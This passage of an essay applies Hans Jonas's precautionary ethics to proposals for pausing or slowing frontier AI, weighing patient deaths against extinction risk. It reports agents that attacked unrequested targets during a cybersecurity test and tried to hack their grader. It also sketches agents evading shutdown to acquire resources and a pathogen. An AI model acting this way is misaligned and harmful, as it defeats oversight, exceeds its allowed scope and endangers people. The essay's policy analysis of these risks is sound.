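| Average lifespan | Births a year | Share of people under 18 |
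|---|---|---|
| 73 years | 110 million | 25% |
| 150 years | 53 million | 12% |
| 1,400 years | 6 million | 1.3% |

A world in which about one person in 80 is a child would be much like the one Jonas feared. With the lifespan of 150 years that Amodei thinks possible, one person in eight would still be a child, so the objection is much weaker. The argument about memory is speculative however long people live, and people already forget most of their childhood without becoming someone else.

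Accepting one's own death is also different from withholding treatment from another person. An 80-year-old may find comfort in the thought of making room for new people, but that is no reason to tell a neighbour of the same age, who would like another 20 years, to make room too. People who don't exist yet can't demand the neighbour's place, since Jonas himself says they make no claims.

In the lecture where he praises mortality, Jonas also says that civilisation has a duty to fight premature death throughout the world, whether the cause is disease, hunger or war. This is in tension with his earlier statement that progress is optional. He could reply that doctors can prevent many early deaths with existing medicines, so the duty is to deliver those, and new discoveries remain optional. But a seven-year-old with an untreatable brain tumour will also die prematurely, and only a discovery can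 help. A halt that delays the discovery works against something Jonas considered a duty.

Jonas therefore has a good answer to people who say that every delay is a killing, or that the needs of the sick entitle a company to gamble with everyone's life. His answer to those who want to live for a thousand years will mostly persuade people who already share his view of death. But the child's parents might accept that humanity's survival comes first and ask only whether the halt has to last so long or cover so much research. They aren't asking anyone to risk humanity's survival, so Jonas can't answer them by saying that nobody has the right to risk it.

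## Ban, pause or slower pace: what the rule would ask of AI developers

How much a halt to AI would harm sick people depends on the kind of halt. The best-known proposals range from a worldwide ban with no end date to a six-week delay to the start of one company's training run, though critics tend to call any of them a freeze.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most severe proposal, a treaty that would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement against building superintelligence until two conditions are met, which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting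 group, published *AI 2040*, whose scenario, Plan A, has governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The mildest measure is Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Who decides | What ends it |
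|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ban | Training more capable AI, and publishing research that makes it easier | Ordinary computing, and permitted work in monitored data centres | The governments that sign | No date |
| October statement | Building superintelligence | All less capable AI | The statement names nobody | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
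| Plan A | Secret research and very fast progress | Open research and slow growth in what models can do | The United States, China and other governments | In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| Anthropic's delay | One pretraining run, from November to January, and general release of new frontier models | Research, and sales of current models | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security, alignment and misuse filters |

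"Freeze" fairly describes the treaty ban, since nobody could train a more capable general model anywhere, but it doesn't fit the other proposals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants AI research in which "there's progress every year but it's not crazy". Companies would publish "everything but the model weights", as he put it in Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders could check their work. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing, so the plan delays it by ten years.

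The October statement sounds stricter than Plan A but might restrain companies less. A company could train one model after another, each slightly better than the last, and deny that any of them was superintelligence. Someone would have to define the threshold for superintelligence and enforce it.

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January will presumably be better than the one they would have started in November.

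The group's estimates for other measures are larger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, supply the last one.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | AI can do all AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
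| Wait 60–90 days instead | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |
| Limit research on making models more capable to 15% of computing power | The period of runaway AI progress starts about a year later |

Anthropic will try the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is so short because researchers keep using their best existing model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

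The cost of the six-week delay also looks small. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but they evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin Anthropic.

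Patients would also lose little. Suppose useful abilities also arrive two or three days late, and mature AI medicine would prevent 5 percent of deaths, as in the earlier example. The delay would then lead to between 17,000 and 25,000 deaths if the whole delay reached patients, or a tenth as many if only a tenth of it did. A one-year delay would lead to 3.1 million. Anthropic's measure would therefore lead to less than 1 percent as many deaths as a year's halt, but it would also give people less than 1 percent as much extra time.

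Extra time is only one of the benefits. Anthropic also wants to make the model's weights harder to steal, and Nolan reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety work. If these efforts succeed, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost on schedule, a benefit that the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't include.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of the online post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance, but an auditor who could see how the company used its computers would provide more.

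### Jonas in defence of Yudkowsky

Fernando Henriques, a philosopher at the Federal University of Alagoas in Brazil, thinks Jonas's rule supports something much closer to the treaty ban. His *Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025) defends an article that Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in 2023. That spring, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take 30 years or more, and that people who failed at the first attempt wouldn't be alive to learn from it. He asked instead for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training and air strikes on data centres that break the rules.

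Henriques doesn't claim the expertise to defend Yudkowsky's technical claims, but he argues that under Jonas's priority of the bad prognosis, even the possibility of humanity's destruction is reason enough to pause. If the critics of AI are right and nobody pauses, he argues, "you and your children die" and later generations never exist, whereas if governments pause and the optimists turn out to be right, the pause will only have interrupted technological development and capitalist competition.

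This comparison leaves out the patients. On the same 5 percent assumption, a 30-year moratorium would lead to about 93 million deaths if it delayed their treatments by the full 30 years. Henriques could still be right, because reducing the chance of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points would save as many expected lives, counting only the 8 billion people alive now, and Yudkowsky thinks the danger is far greater than that. But anyone who defends so long a ban has to say roughly how likely the disaster is, which Henriques hoped to avoid by arguing only that it is possible.

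A bare possibility of disaster is also too weak a standard, because it would count against the moratorium as well. Steel's consistency test rules out enforcing a ban with air strikes on a nuclear-armed state. Henriques cites somewhat better evidence than he uses in his argument. In a 2022 survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that people will fail to control advanced AI, leading to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Expert opinion is stronger evidence than a bare possibility, though it doesn't explain in detail how the disaster would happen.

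### A prohibition that can end

In his abstract, Henriques asks for less than Yudkowsky does. He wants people to restrain new technologies until they have enough data to rule out the bad forecasts. This conditional delay seems to fit Jonas's rule better, because the rule forbids gambling with humanity, and a technology stops being such a gamble once nobody has a well-grounded account of how it could end in disaster.

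The condition for ending a delay has to be one that people can meet. Nobody could rule out every bad forecast, so a delay that lasted until they did would in effect be a permanent ban. Bostrom warns that even a pause meant to be temporary can become permanent. If the prohibition can start only when a danger is well grounded, it should end when the danger no longer is. Developers might have to show, for example, that they can tell when a model is deceiving them, and that independent testers keep failing to make it escape its controls.

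*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One limit would be on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Larsen and colleagues like the idea but point out that a company could game the measure, and they think other ways of slowing down would work better.

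A slower pace without such a limit is harder to reconcile with Jonas. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei to be suggesting a speed of 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

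A slower pace helps if developers can recognize a danger in time to stop. Amodei believes that researchers increasingly can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that they can learn a lot from today's models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to slow down, but it assumes that the lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones, which developers can't check in advance.

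Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under Jonas's rule, where humanity is at stake, a company would instead have to stop until it had good grounds to believe that it could build the system safely. Anthropic's delay partly fits this rule, because the company decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached, and says it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January. But Anthropic decides whether it has met its own standard. Amodei has suggested that Congress let a federal agency decide when a pause is warranted, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. That would take the decision away from the company that loses money by waiting.

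### A drug-design model and a general agent

Suppose a company wants to train a model that only designs molecules to treat scarred lungs. Chemists make the most promising ones, and doctors test them on volunteers. The most likely bad outcome is a drug that doesn't work or that harms some of the volunteers. This harm would be serious, but doctors can notice it and stop the trial.

Someone could also misuse the model. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that they had changed a drug-design program so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A government has good reason to control who can use such a program. But poison doesn't spread from person to person, so there is no well-grounded account of how it could kill everyone,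 and Jonas's rule doesn't apply. Officials can weigh the risk of misuse against the lives that new drugs would save. Even Yudkowsky, in the *Time* article, considered an exemption for AI trained only on problems in biology, provided it never reached the point of talking or planning, though he would have given it up if it complicated the ban. (A program that designed viruses would be a much harder case.)

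Suppose another company wants to train a general agent that can work for weeks without supervision, write its own programs and copy itself to other computers. It might help the same patients by planning experiments that no human had thought of. But there is already some evidence of how it could go wrong. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei says that they went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

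That wouldn't end humanity either, so the rule applies only if there is a credible path from there to extinction. The agents might use the stolen computers to keep running after their makers tried to switch them off, then acquire money and pay people to make a pathogen. Agents have already broken into computers, which is something like the first step, but they have done nothing like the last. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is enough to make the path credible. But the evidence is much better than for a story in which emission cuts lead to nuclear war, because investigators have seen part of the behaviour and companies are trying to build the missing abilities.

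If the danger is well grounded, the priority of the bad prognosis requires the company not to train the agent until the company can show that it will be able to control it. The company can't justify going ahead by citing the patients the agent might save, because their deaths, however many, wouldn't end humanity. The drug-design company can use that argument, because its risks are of the same kind as its benefits. So the rule can halt one project and allow the other, even if both are trying to cure the same disease.

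The answer depends on what a system can do, so it may change as a company develops the system. If the first company let its model order chemicals, run a laboratory and rewrite its own code, it would need to make the same case as the second company.

### If only the careful stop

The strongest practical objection to telling the second company to wait is that a less careful one may go ahead. Amodei makes a similar argument when he calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the objection with numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. If Anthropic alone stops as a precaution, the chance of disaster doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

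If those numbers are right, this is a good argument against stopping alone, but they still leave a 20 percent chance of disaster. If both companies waited until either could proceed with a 10 percent risk, everyone would be safer than if Anthropic had won the race. The objection therefore supports joint restraint, if an agreement is possible.

Every company can also justify continuing by telling itself that its rivals are worse. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all carry on partly because each sees himself as the lesser evil. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest, and even that company gives the others a reason to hurry by staying in the race.

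The objection is also weaker against small delays. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An actual six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's measure delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, rivals gain almost nothing from it. A company can't easily call a delay a great sacrifice if it also says the delay won't harm its lead.

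Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants American developers to pause research now, to gain time and show China that they are serious. He then wants the government to try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

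Slowing AI development in the US might slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and may steal American methods, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. They also report that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, which suggests that some people working in the race don't think it has to continue.

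Plan A tries to work out what an agreement would involve. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* likewise calls joint regulation with China the linchpin. The plan's openness helps because a government is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rival has. The plan also relies on a form of deterrence it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If that led one nuclear power to attack another's data centres, it could cause the kind of catastrophe the plan is supposed to prevent.

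The two governments have only begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Two years earlier, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not address how fast companies develop AI.

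Neither government has publicly agreed to train fewer or weaker models, or to let the other inspect its data centres. An incident channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, but it may be a start. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their nuclear hotline in June 1963, and within two months they signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A similar nine-year wait could be too long for AI, since the AI Futures Project expects companies to build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years.
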